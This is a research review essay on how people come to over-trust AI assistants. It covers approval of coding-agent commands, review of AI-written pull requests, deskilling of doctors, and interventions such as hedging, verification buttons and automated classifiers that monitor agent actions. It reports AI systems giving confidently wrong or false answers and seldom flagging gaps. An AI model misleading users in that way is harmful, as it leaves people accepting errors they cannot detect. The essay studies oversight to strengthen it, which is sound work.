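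The 17% and the 5% come from different people, so part of the decline may not reflect a change in anyone's behaviour. Testers who click through requests quickly are more likely to reach 50 of them, so the late group may have contained a larger share of people who never read closely.

The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, and developers whose own files were at risk might read more carefully. On the other hand, people usually take more care when they know someone is evaluating them. Anthropic also had a reason to want a low figure, because it published the experiment to justify making "auto mode" the default in its coding agent, Claude Code. In this mode, an automated classifier, rather than the user, reviews the agent's actions, and it blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands.

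In Anthropic's usage data from real work, users rejected only 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. Anthropic takes the 3% figure as a sign that many users approve permission requests by reflex. The higher rate for plans is evidence against the idea that users come to trust the agent in general and then check everything less, because such users should rarely reject plans either.

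The two figures are hard to compare, however. A user can reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach, whereas most permission requests are for routine commands that nobody would object to. If one request in fifty deserves rejection, someone who judges every request correctly will reject 2%. Without knowing how many requests were dangerous, we can't tell whether 3% is too low.

By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had also written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and this share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. These are deliberate choices, unlike habitually clicking "yes", but users could make them out of trust or just annoyance.

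Such rules also change how the rejection rate should be interpreted. If users exempt the commands they always approve, the remaining requests should be riskier on average, and careful users should reject a larger share of them. The rejection rate will be hard to track much further, because new sessions on most individual and team plans have started in auto mode by default since August.

### Seven months of reviewing AI-written code

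Reviewing finished code takes more thought than approving a command, and public records of it cover a longer period. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examines pull requests (proposed changes to a software project) that AI agents submitted to public GitHub projects. A reviewer can approve a pull request, ask for changes or only comment. The study followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of these requests, with 11,429 reviews in total between January and July 2025.

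| Measure | Periods compared | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the code | First and second half of each person's reviews | 30.1% | 36.8% |
| Reviews that approved the code | First and last tenth by experience | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that asked for changes | First and last tenth by experience | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code per review | First and last tenth by experience | 1.01 | 0.79 |
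| Median delay before the review | First and second half of each person's reviews | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours |

Approval rose for 52% of reviewers, fell for 28% and stayed the same for the rest. Comparing halves is safer than comparing tenths because it compares each person with themselves. The tenths pool everyone's reviews by experience, so the last tenth may come mostly from the few people who did the most reviewing.

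These percentages are shares of reviews, not of pull requests, and one pull request can receive several reviews. About 60% of the earliest reviews neither approved the code nor asked for changes. If a reviewer submits two reviews with only comments and then a third approving the pull request, the approval rate is 33%. If a later pull request needs only one round of comments before approval, the rate is 50%, although the reviewer approved both. Approval rates could therefore rise because the agents' code needed less discussion.

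The researchers also looked at reviews of human-written code in the same projects. In January, reviewers approved AI-written code less often than human-written code (30.7% compared with 37.8%). By June, approval of human-written code had fallen to 29.1%, and reviewers approved AI-written code about 10 points more often. So reviewers had not simply become more lenient. A growing workload is also a less likely cause of the rise, since busy reviewers should have rushed through human-written code as well.

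That leaves three main explanations: reviewers had good reason to trust the agents more, they trusted them more than the code deserved, or they had got used to agents' pull requests and stopped reading them closely. Yu and colleagues favour the third, habituation, mainly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most (ρ = −0.56). The researchers argue that people who had merely updated their opinion of the agents would approve more but inspect the code as thoroughly as before.

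This argument is weak for two reasons. Better code gives reviewers less to comment on, so comments would fall as approvals rose even if reviewers read every line. And by the break-even rule, someone who correctly expects fewer errors should inspect less. The longer delays don't support the argument either, because they were measured from when the agent submitted the code, and a review that came 13 hours later may have taken two minutes or an hour.

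We would need to know whether the code got better to decide between these explanations, but the study didn't measure that. All four main agents received updates during the seven months. The typical size of a pull request hardly changed, but size doesn't measure correctness.

The researchers tried to distinguish the effect of reviewers' experience from that of updates to the agents by estimating, for each of 343 reviewers, whether the number of earlier reviews or the calendar date better predicted approval. If updates were responsible, the date should matter. They found that experience mattered and the date made little difference. But a person's experience and the date always increase together, and the typical reviewer had only 17 reviews, too few to separate the two effects reliably. People may also have learned with experience which tasks to give an agent, so its code could improve for them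 without any update.

A follow-up study could measure how often developers later had to undo or fix changes that reviewers had approved. If this rate stayed the same or fell while reviewers commented less, the reviewers were probably right to relax, but if it rose, they were missing more errors.

### From approving to interrupting

Reviewers on GitHub see the agent's work when it is finished, but users of a coding agent can also watch it working. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of their sessions. Among people with around 750 sessions, this rose to more than 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is the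 stretch of work from when the agent starts until it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it.)

Interruptions did not fall as users gained experience, so experience probably does not just make people careless. Anthropic suggests that users shift from approving every step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. Wu and colleagues similarly propose that developers who approve actions without close review may have moved their attention to watching the agent.

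Several other things could produce the same numbers. Claude Code asked for approval by default, so new users may have approved each action only because they hadn't yet changed the setting. People also bring harder tasks to the agent as they learn to use it, and harder tasks need more correction.

Frequent users may also have been different from the start. The analysis of approvals, which Anthropic published on 18 February 2026, included only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. People who disliked the agent are unlikely to have used it that much, so part of the rise may come from sceptics leaving, as in the example of the users who quit.

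Interruptions are also an uncertain sign of scrutiny. When Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause, 32% were to provide missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone. Suppose one user approves ten actions in each turn, while another lets all ten run and interrupts one turn in eleven. A reader of the log can tell that the first user had a chance to stop each action, but not whether she read any of them or whether the second user watched the ten turns that ran without interruption.

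The length of the longest turns is even harder to interpret. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest one in a thousand went from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth across model releases, which Anthropic takes as a sign that better models weren't the only cause. Its explanations include growing trust, more ambitious tasks, and product improvements. But the median turn stayed at around 45 seconds, and the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling.

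The study's only figures on both supervision and success come from Anthropic's own employees. From August to December 2025, their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This looks like a justified reduction in supervision rather than drift. But Claude also judged whether each task had succeeded. If it missed the same mistakes as the employees, both the measured success rate and the employees' trust would be too high.

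The study also measured how often Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification, which is related to the model's expressed confidence. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. To look for evidence of the loop's fourth premise, Anthropic could compare how often the agent asks new and experienced users for clarification on tasks of similar complexity. If it asked experienced users less often, their way of writing might be making it more confident, but they might also give clearer instructions.

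### Credit ratings with feedback

Coders can run a program to see whether it works, but people in many other jobs have to wait for someone to tell them the answer. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2025) told participants the answers in *When Do Individuals Believe in Themselves Rather Than in Artificial Intelligence?*, which reports two main and four supplementary studies of three sessions each. Participants estimated companies' credit ratings, saw advice from an AI that was more accurate than they were, and could then revise their estimates. Over the sessions, the estimates they made before seeing the advice became more similar to the AI's.

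*The Confidence Equation*, the researchers' account in the Journal of Management Studies, gives more detail on the studies. Participants made 30 decisions and received feedback on their own accuracy and the AI's. They came to rely more on the AI's advice, and the further they moved towards it, the more accurate they were. They never deferred to it completely, and their final answers usually stayed closer to their own first estimates. Replications with full-time employees gave broadly similar results.

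Reliance can grow over several sessions when people see how well an AI performs. But this growth isn't drift, because the AI was better than they were. It also doesn't show what happens when people get no feedback, which is the condition the loop depends on.

The change in first estimates may not reflect trust. Suppose a company's correct rating is 70 out of 100, the AI says 68, and a beginner guesses 50. After some practice, she guesses 65. She is now 3 points from the AI instead of 18, but this would happen whether she had learned from the AI's advice or from the correct answers. Cases in which the AI was badly wrong would be more informative. If it said 80 and her guesses on similar companies moved towards 80 rather than 70, she would be copying its mistakes.

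In some of the studies, participants also saw the company's credit score from the year before. They were much more likely to follow the AI's advice when it was close to this score. That is sensible if the two sources are independent, but not if one only repeats the other, as a memo copied from an assistant's answer would.

*The Influences of AI Locus of Causality and Trust in AI* (Lee, Cho and Woo, 2026) found that how well people made decisions influenced their trust in AI over time. The legal researcher seldom finds out how well she did.

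### Trust and confidence over six months

*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* gave students and staff at a German university campus the same survey three times over six months. Their average rating of AI's reliability rose from 4.1 to 5.0 on a scale from 1 to 8, then stayed about the same at 4.9. The share of respondents who used AI daily rose from 52% to 96%. Respondents also became less confident in checking answers to difficult problems, and the share who thought they could solve such problems alone fell from 90% to 73%.

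This is close to what the loop would produce, since people rated AI as more reliable while feeling less able to check it. But the three survey waves were small, with 21, 36 and 23 respondents, and some people dropped out between waves while others joined. Students made up 43% of the first group and 61% of the last. The results compare group averages, so they don't show how any one person changed.

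*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* reports no significance tests. In a rough calculation that treats the first and last waves as separate random samples, the 0.8-point rise in perceived reliability has a margin of error of about 0.8 points. The fall of about 18 percentage points in confidence in checking has a margin of about 25. Both changes could therefore be mostly chance.

Even if people's confidence did fall, that doesn't mean they checked less. They may have become more realistic about their abilities after discovering AI mistakes they had missed. The share who said they used AI to check whether something was correct rose from 52% to 70%. Whether this helps depends on what they checked and how, because an AI may miss its own errors.

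Each survey also included the same four mathematical problems. The last asked for the most profitable plan under several constraints, and the share of people who called it complex rose from 32% to 61%. Either the later respondents were less comfortable with maths or people had become less sure of themselves. Surveying the same people each time would have distinguished these explanations.

In the last wave, 94% of those asked believed that the AI's answer to this problem was correct, while only 48% of respondents solved it correctly. However, only people who had used ChatGPT received the question about belief, so the two percentages may describe different groups.

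### Checking less and being less able to check

If the legal researcher went back to opening every case, she might still find fewer errors than she did in her first weeks, because she is out of practice. Records of how often people check don't show whether they have lost skill. One way to find out is to test how well people do without the AI.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors' unaided work before and after they had used AI. In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks through the bowel with a camera for growths called adenomas, which can turn into cancer. Late in 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and then used it on some days but not others. The study covered 19 experienced doctors, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the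 three months before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without it.

These doctors had no AI advice to over-rely on during those examinations, so if the AI caused the decline, it must have changed how they looked for adenomas themselves. That still might not be a loss of skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who regularly use AI become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people found fewer breast cancers on X-rays when they expected help from a computer. Focus might recover more quickly than skill, which would take practice to regain.

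But the AI may not have caused the decline. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), the clinical AI researcher Venet Osmani suggested that this extra work might have caused the decline. Busy doctors may inspect the bowel more quickly, but the study didn't report how long they took, as Zhou (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*.

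The patients also differed between the two periods. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, and the decline remained, but Zhou notes that other differences could have affected the result. Chance could also have contributed. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest declines, as would be expected if those early rates had been unusually high.

The examinations with AI give another reason for doubt. In the months after the system arrived, doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, no higher than their rate before they had it. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients would lower detection both with and without AI. Carelessness learned from the AI might do the same, so the AI could still have had an effect, but the study can't separate that effect from other changes at the time.

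*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer trial in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, so the Norwegian rates in the table are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

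| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norwegian, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norwegian, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before they had it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may be temporary. When researchers measured the Polish doctors' unaided work, those doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it.

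The Norwegian results are less reassuring than they seem. The AI didn't help the experienced doctors find more polyps, so they may never have come to depend on it. The less experienced doctors did benefit, but they were still learning, and their examinations before and after the AI were on average about a year and a half apart, so ordinary practice could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of these seven doctors also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. Even for the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall of about 5 percentage points, nearly as large as the Polish one.

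Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' detection rates without AI did not decline after their hospital introduced it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, identified only one piece of direct evidence of deskilling, the Polish study.

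## Which interventions reduce missed errors

An intervention can lower people's trust in an assistant without reducing the number of errors they miss. It can also reduce missed errors by making people reject nearly everything, including good advice. A fair test therefore counts both the wrong answers people still accept and the right ones they reject. Raees and Papangelis note that several interventions have had a neutral or negative effect on appropriate reliance. Nearly all of the experiments lasted a single session, so they can't show what would happen to the legal researcher over three months.

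### Selective hedging

The simplest way to change an assistant's wording is to make it hedge every answer. This fails because a hedge is informative only if it appears on wrong answers more often than on right ones:

odds that a hedged answer is wrong = usual odds of a wrong answer × (share of wrong answers with a hedge / share of right answers with a hedge)

If every answer has a hedge, the last term is 1 and the odds don't change, so the user still doesn't know which answers to check. If she responds by accepting fewer answers, she rejects right ones along with wrong ones, as people did when the adviser in the logic puzzles sounded unsure.

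Checking the answers a model hedges catches only slightly more errors than checking the same number at random. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found hedges in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time, compared with 40% for unhedged ones. These figures imply that about 17 in every 100 answers were hedged and 44 were wrong. A user who checked only the 17 hedged answers would catch about 11 of the 44 errors, compared with seven or eight from checking 17 answers at random.

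If the legal researcher's assistant hedged in the same way, its 5% error rate would split into 10.5% for hedged citations and 4.3% for the rest. Both rates are well above her break-even rate of 1.25%, so she should ignore the hedges and check everything. The hedges would help only if checks took much longer. At 90 minutes per check, the break-even rate would be 7.5%, and she should check only the hedged citations.

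The experiment with puzzle pieces by Poelitz and colleagues shows what better wording could achieve. The table applies the acceptance rates they measured to an imaginary assistant that makes 80 right placements and 20 wrong ones. (In the experiment, about 64% of the placements were wrong.)

| What people saw | Wrong placements accepted (of 20) | Right placements not accepted (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
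| Original message | 16 | 17 |
| Message with a precise description of the piece | 11 | 17 |
| Description, plus hedges on about half of the wrong placements | 7 | 21 |
| Description, plus hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 10 | 32 |
| Original message and the board itself | 6 | 28 |

People who didn't accept a placement could undo it, ask the AI to explain, or give a clearer instruction, so the result was often a delay rather than a lost answer.

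The precise description seems to offer the best tradeoff. It added about five words and prevented over a quarter of the missed errors, with almost no loss of correct placements. It worked because people knew which piece they had asked for and could compare it with the description. A legal assistant could similarly quote the sentence of the judgment it relies on, but the researcher would need to know the quotation was real.

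Adding hedges based on the model's own uncertainty would lead people to catch one or two more errors than the description alone, but also to question 15 more correct placements. The differences between these two conditions were not statistically significant. Of these hedges, 69% fell on wrong placements, barely more than the 64% expected from random hedging. When a hedge fell on a correct placement, acceptance dropped from 87% to 49%.

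Even perfect hedges worked partly by making people more careful in general. They reduced acceptance of hedged wrong placements from 59% to 34%, but acceptance of unhedged wrong placements also fell, from 51% to 37%.

The models' uncertainty was a poor guide to their errors because it missed one common source of them. When the researchers made instructions vaguer, the models became less sure. Adding pieces that looked like the right one led to many more errors, but the models were almost as sure as before. A legal assistant might make the same kind of mistake by confusing two cases with similar names.

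An assistant could also ask for clarification when an instruction is unclear. When Poelitz and colleagues replayed the instructions to GPT-5, it did so for 22% of those the original AI had got wrong and 11% of those it had got right. GPT-5.5 asked much less often. When models in *Wrong with Confidence* answered a question that left out a detail they needed, they stated their assumption or mentioned the gap only 6% of the time.

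Showing people a model's confidence has worked in some settings. *Engaging with AI* (2025) reports that a confidence display made people follow the AI more when it was right and less when it was wrong. But this helps only if the model's confidence reliably distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, which it did not do in the puzzle task.

### Displays and tools for checking

More detailed displays of uncertainty don't necessarily make people more careful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, four of the eight medical answers each person saw were wrong. Without any display, people accepted an estimated 52% of the wrong answers and 83% of the right ones. When the display highlighted uncertain words, they accepted 57% and 89%, perhaps because they took the unhighlighted words as confirmed. When it gave one score for the whole answer, they accepted 55% and 77%, which is worse on both counts than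 no display, though not significantly. None of the displays raised accuracy, which stayed between 62% and 66%.

Explanations can also lead people to miss more errors. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations tended to increase reliance on right and wrong answers alike, while sources that people could check reduced reliance on wrong ones. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking took less effort than doing the task unaided. We would expect this if people weigh the effort of each check.

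In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested a more direct tool. They told 477 people that they were helping to test an AI health assistant, and each person sent it one prepared question. The assistant replied with false information, such as that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. Some replies were chattier than others. The researchers also randomly assigned each person a warning icon, a button they had to click to check the evidence, an optional button for checking it, or nothing.

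In *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, written for Penn State University, McVerry (2026) reports that an icon alone did not lower trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button, and those who checked were less likely to accept the false claims. Nearly half of the people given the optional button used it.

Some of those who chose to click may have doubted the answer already, so their lower trust doesn't prove that the button changed their minds. The required button is a better test because everyone who had it needed to click it to proceed. But the assistant gave only false information, so the experiment couldn't show whether the tool also made people doubt true answers. Each person also saw just one answer, which is too few to develop a habit of clicking the button without reading the result.

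Optional checks may also miss the people who need them most. *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search* (Knor, Reiss and colleagues, 2026) reports a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of an example at once to estimate the effect of each. Prompting people to verify information didn't make them more likely to check it and may even have reduced scrutiny. People were more likely to verify information they already doubted and less likely to verify information whose sources looked highly credible. By the third month the legal researcher has few doubts left, so she would probably ignore an optional button.

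Even when a tool lowers trust, people may not change how they work. Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built *PaperTrail*, an interface that splits a model's answer into claims, matches each one to evidence in the source papers, and marks unsupported claims. It also shows which claims in the papers the answer left out. In their study, 26 NASA researchers edited two model-written drafts of about 300 words, one with PaperTrail and one with ordinary source citations.

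Average trust in the model was significantly lower with PaperTrail (3.7 out of 7) than with citations (4.2). Yet people changed the drafts about as much in both cases. The researchers measured reliance by the similarity between the edited text and the original, which averaged 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with citations on a scale from 0 to 1. People also found PaperTrail harder to use, rating its usability at 4.5, compared with 5.1 for citations.

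This measure of reliance is a poor indicator of missed errors. Someone who corrected one false number in a draft would score about 0.99, almost the same as someone who changed nothing. Someone who polished every sentence but left the false number would score much lower. PaperTrail may therefore have helped people fix errors without affecting the average, or it may not have helped at all. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that learning the new interface in the limited time (about 20 minutes per task) left people less attention for editing.

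### Cognitive forcing

Designers can use cognitive forcing, which interrupts people to make them think before they accept an answer, instead of giving them more information. For example, a system can make people answer first or wait before they see the AI's advice. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where a checklist or a "diagnostic time-out" serves the same purpose.

Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that cognitive forcing reduced overreliance more than explanations did. But Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* that people tended to dislike the versions that worked best.

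Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites a study with 373 participants in which three forms of cognitive forcing failed to reduce bias from AI advice about whether psychiatric patients might become violent. They failed especially among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who might need the help most.

Ghosh and colleagues tested prompts on tasks closer to office work. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with a plan and a draft from an AI. Three of the five contained deliberate errors. Before giving feedback on the draft, one group had to identify assumptions behind the plan, another had to consider what would happen if a step changed, and a third had to do both. A fourth group got no prompt.

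The group that looked for assumptions accepted the fewest flawed drafts, and the group that considered "what if" questions accepted the most. This difference was significant, but neither group differed significantly from the group with no prompt. Doing both exercises wasn't clearly better either. The assumptions prompt didn't increase reported workload or lead people to reject more good drafts, so it may be worth testing again with more people. Participants rated the "what if" questions as more helpful, which is a good reason not to choose an intervention based on user ratings.

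An adjusted analysis in the same paper associated the assumptions prompt with less accurate feedback than no prompt. It also found that people did better on the flawed drafts, although the raw results show they did worse. These two reversals suggest that the analysis may have swapped accurate and inaccurate answers.

Requiring people to answer before they see the AI's answer can also take more time than the AI saves. Suppose a task takes 40 minutes to do without AI, and reviewing the AI's work takes 10. If the user must do every task first, each one takes 50 minutes. If she does so for a random one in ten tasks, the average is 14 minutes, and she gets regular practice at working alone.

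### Learning from errors

A user who has seen an assistant fail may be less likely to accept its next mistake, as happened in the life-support simulation. Trainers can stage such failures, but the benefit may be narrow. In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, people who experienced missed alarms in training became more careful about the system's alarms but not about its diagnoses.

Training for the legal researcher should include several kinds of failure, such as an invented case, a real case with the wrong holding, and a rule that a court later overturned. The training would take perhaps an afternoon, but it is unclear how long the effect would last.

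Feedback after each answer would remind people that the assistant can be wrong. However, many people in the experiments with deceptive advisers still followed a misleading adviser on topics they knew little about.

Most offices would have to create this feedback. In her third month, the legal researcher notices about one error per hundred citations and misses four. Suppose the firm also plants two false citations per hundred and later tells her about any she missed. This takes 20 minutes per hundred citations, at ten minutes per planted error, and triples the number of errors she learns of. But planted errors show her only that her own checking is poor, so the firm should also tell her the assistant's measured accuracy.

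An audit of the citations she has accepted would find real missed errors. About one in 25 is wrong, so a colleague who spends 15 minutes on each citation would take a little over six hours to find an error. A missed error takes 20 hours to repair, so the audit would be worthwhile even if it didn't change her behaviour.

### Support that adapts to trust

People may need a warning mainly when they trust an assistant too much, so warning them only then might work better. Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) tested this in *Adjust for Trust* with laypeople answering science questions and doctors diagnosing invented patients. Participants gave their own answer to each of 30 problems, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and made a final decision. They then learned which answer was correct and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

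Trust still affected people's decisions even when they got feedback after every problem. When doctors had first given a different diagnosis, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. Doctors rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% when it was higher.

In some groups, the AI added reasons why it might be wrong whenever a person's trust was above 8. In others, it added reasons in favour of its answer when trust was below 5. The researchers also tested the combination with a real model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the science questions, with 30 people in each group:

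| Outcome | No added reasons | Reasons matched to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted when trust was high | 56% | 42% |
| Right answers rejected when trust was low | 65% | 44% |
| Correct final decisions when trust was high or low | 58% | 68% |

The intervention reduced missed errors without a matching loss of good advice, which few other interventions have done. A ten-second pause before people could accept an answer also reduced overreliance when trust was high. A message claiming that the AI was "thinking" didn't help when trust was low.

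These comparisons may exaggerate the benefit because they select decisions by the person's trust level, which the added reasons could change. If counterarguments lower some people's trust to 7, their next decisions no longer count as high-trust, and the people still in the high-trust group may differ from the high-trust people in the other group.

The method would also be hard to use at work, since few people will rate their trust after every answer. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from earlier interactions, but their best estimate correlated at only 0.51 with people's ratings, and none of their methods reliably identified moments of high or low trust.

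High trust may also be justified. If the assistant were right 99% of the time, interrupting everyone whose trust is above 8 would waste time. In long-term use, a better trigger for warnings would be the gap between the accuracy a user expects and the accuracy an expert has measured. The legal researcher expects one error per hundred citations when there are five, so she would get warnings until her estimate improved.

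### Changes to who checks what

Organisations can also change who checks the work, instead of trying to make each person more careful. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that organisations can encourage overreliance by treating AI systems as authoritative.

If attention fades over a long series of approvals, managers could rotate reviewers. In the experiment with paid testers, people caught about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Suppose the rate is 17% for the first 50 requests and 5% for the next 50. One person reviewing all 100 would catch 11% of the dangerous commands, and two people reviewing 50 each would catch 17%. That is a clear improvement, but they would still miss five in six. New reviewers also know less about the project, so rotation could make subtle errors harder to spot.

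Managers can use long runs of approvals to decide when to audit. If one answer in 20 is wrong, a reviewer who catches every error has only a 5% chance of approving 58 in a row. If one in 100 is wrong, the reviewer has the same chance of approving about 298 in a row. A fixed limit of 50 approvals would therefore raise many false alarms for an accurate assistant. Once a run is suspiciously long, an auditor can check a sample of the approved answers. If 5% of them are wrong, a sample of 20 will include at least one error about 64% of the time.

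Random checks don't depend on anyone noticing a suspicious pattern, and in the mathematical model they kept trust from becoming complete. If the legal researcher had to check one random citation a day, she would spend five hours over 20 working days and find one error on average, which would save 20 hours. She could still do the check carelessly, so someone should occasionally ask her to describe the case she checked.

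Automating routine approvals has the largest measured effect on missed errors, because it doesn't depend on people staying alert. Suppose ten out of 1,000 requests are dangerous. At the rates in Anthropic's experiment, human reviewers would stop one or two of these, while the company's automated classifier would stop about nine.

Asking people to approve every command the classifier lets through would add very little protection. If they caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands it missed, they would stop one more dangerous command for every 6,700 or so original requests. Letting them casually overrule its blocks would be far worse. If they approved blocked commands as readily as the testers approved dangerous ones, the classifier and the people together would stop only 12% of dangerous commands.

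The classifier also has to let harmless commands through, since one that blocked everything would catch 100% of the dangerous ones. Suppose it blocks 1% of harmless commands by mistake. People would then review about 19 blocked commands out of every 1,000, nearly half of them dangerous. They would have good reason to read each one, and enough time to do it.

The same division of labour could help with legal research. A program can look up whether a case exists, but it is harder to automate checking whether the court held what the assistant says. If half of the wrong citations refer to cases that don't exist, the lookup would reduce the error rate from 5% to 2.5%. That is still above the researcher's break-even rate of 1.25%, so she should still read every case. But she would find fewer errors, so her trust might rise even further. The firm would need to tell her which errors the program can't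 catch.

Few interventions address the link from users' trust to the model's confidence. Organisations could label an assistant's claims before storing them where the assistant can search. In the simulations with copied reports, extra training made models much less likely to treat copies as new evidence, but nobody has tested the training in an office.

### When friction becomes a habit

A serious objection to pauses, prompts and required clicks is that people may get used to them and click "I have verified this" without verifying anything.

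The experiment by Srinivasan and Thomason offers some support for this objection. Counterarguments helped less when people saw them on every problem. When the AI was overconfident and trust was high, people did worse seeing them every time than never seeing them. People may have stopped reading them closely. But they also saw counterarguments to correct answers, which could have made them doubt good advice or taught them to ignore counterarguments. A single session of thirty problems can't separate these explanations.

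Friction can save time overall even if its effect fades. A ten-second pause on each of 30 answers a day takes five minutes. If a missed error wastes an hour, the pause breaks even by preventing one every 12 days. At an error rate of 5%, those 12 days would include 18 errors, so the pause could be worthwhile even if people ignored it most of the time. The greater danger is that a manager sees a record of completed checks and drops other safeguards.

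Rarer prompts should take longer to become routine. If people stop reading prompts after about 50, then 40 a day would lose their effect on the second day, and 4 a day would last into the third week. Prompts that ask for something only the source contains, such as the reason the court gave, are also harder to answer without thinking, although a user could ask the assistant for the answer.

Safeguards that don't interrupt the user, such as audits by someone else and automatic lookups, avoid this problem best. Auditors can become careless too, but planted errors can reveal this.

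The table compares the main interventions by the strength of their evidence and how long anyone has tested them.

| Intervention | Link it acts on | Evidence on missed errors and lost advice | Longest known test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging every answer | Wording and acceptance | Reduces acceptance without showing which answers are wrong | One session |
| Precise description of what the AI did | Wording and acceptance | Wrong placements accepted fell from 78% to 57%, with almost no loss of right ones | One session with recorded exchanges |
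| Selective hedging | Wording and acceptance | Works with perfect targeting, but the model's own uncertainty was too poor a guide | One session with recorded exchanges |
| Button for checking evidence | Trust and scrutiny | People who clicked believed false claims less; no test with true ones | One answer |
| PaperTrail | Trust and scrutiny | Lower trust, similar amount of editing; missed errors not measured | Two tasks in one session |
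| Cognitive forcing | Trust and scrutiny | Early success, mixed later results | About an hour in the study by Ghosh and colleagues |
| Training with deliberate failures | Errors and trust | More care with the failure practised, but not with wrong diagnoses | Laboratory study; lasting effect unknown |
| Accuracy feedback | Errors and trust | Less reliance on a misleading assistant, though still high on unfamiliar topics | One session |
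| Support that adapts to trust | Trust and scrutiny | Wrong answers accepted at high trust fell from 56% to 42%; fewer right answers lost at low trust | 30 problems in one session |
| Automatic approval | Replaces routine human scrutiny | Caught 89% of dangerous commands, compared with 13.6% for people | One experiment; default in Claude Code since August 2026 |
| Rotation, audits and random checks | Trust and scrutiny, errors and trust | Supported by calculations and models | No direct test |
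| Labelling or discounting copied claims | Trust and the model's confidence | Copies swayed specially trained models less | Three simulated rounds |
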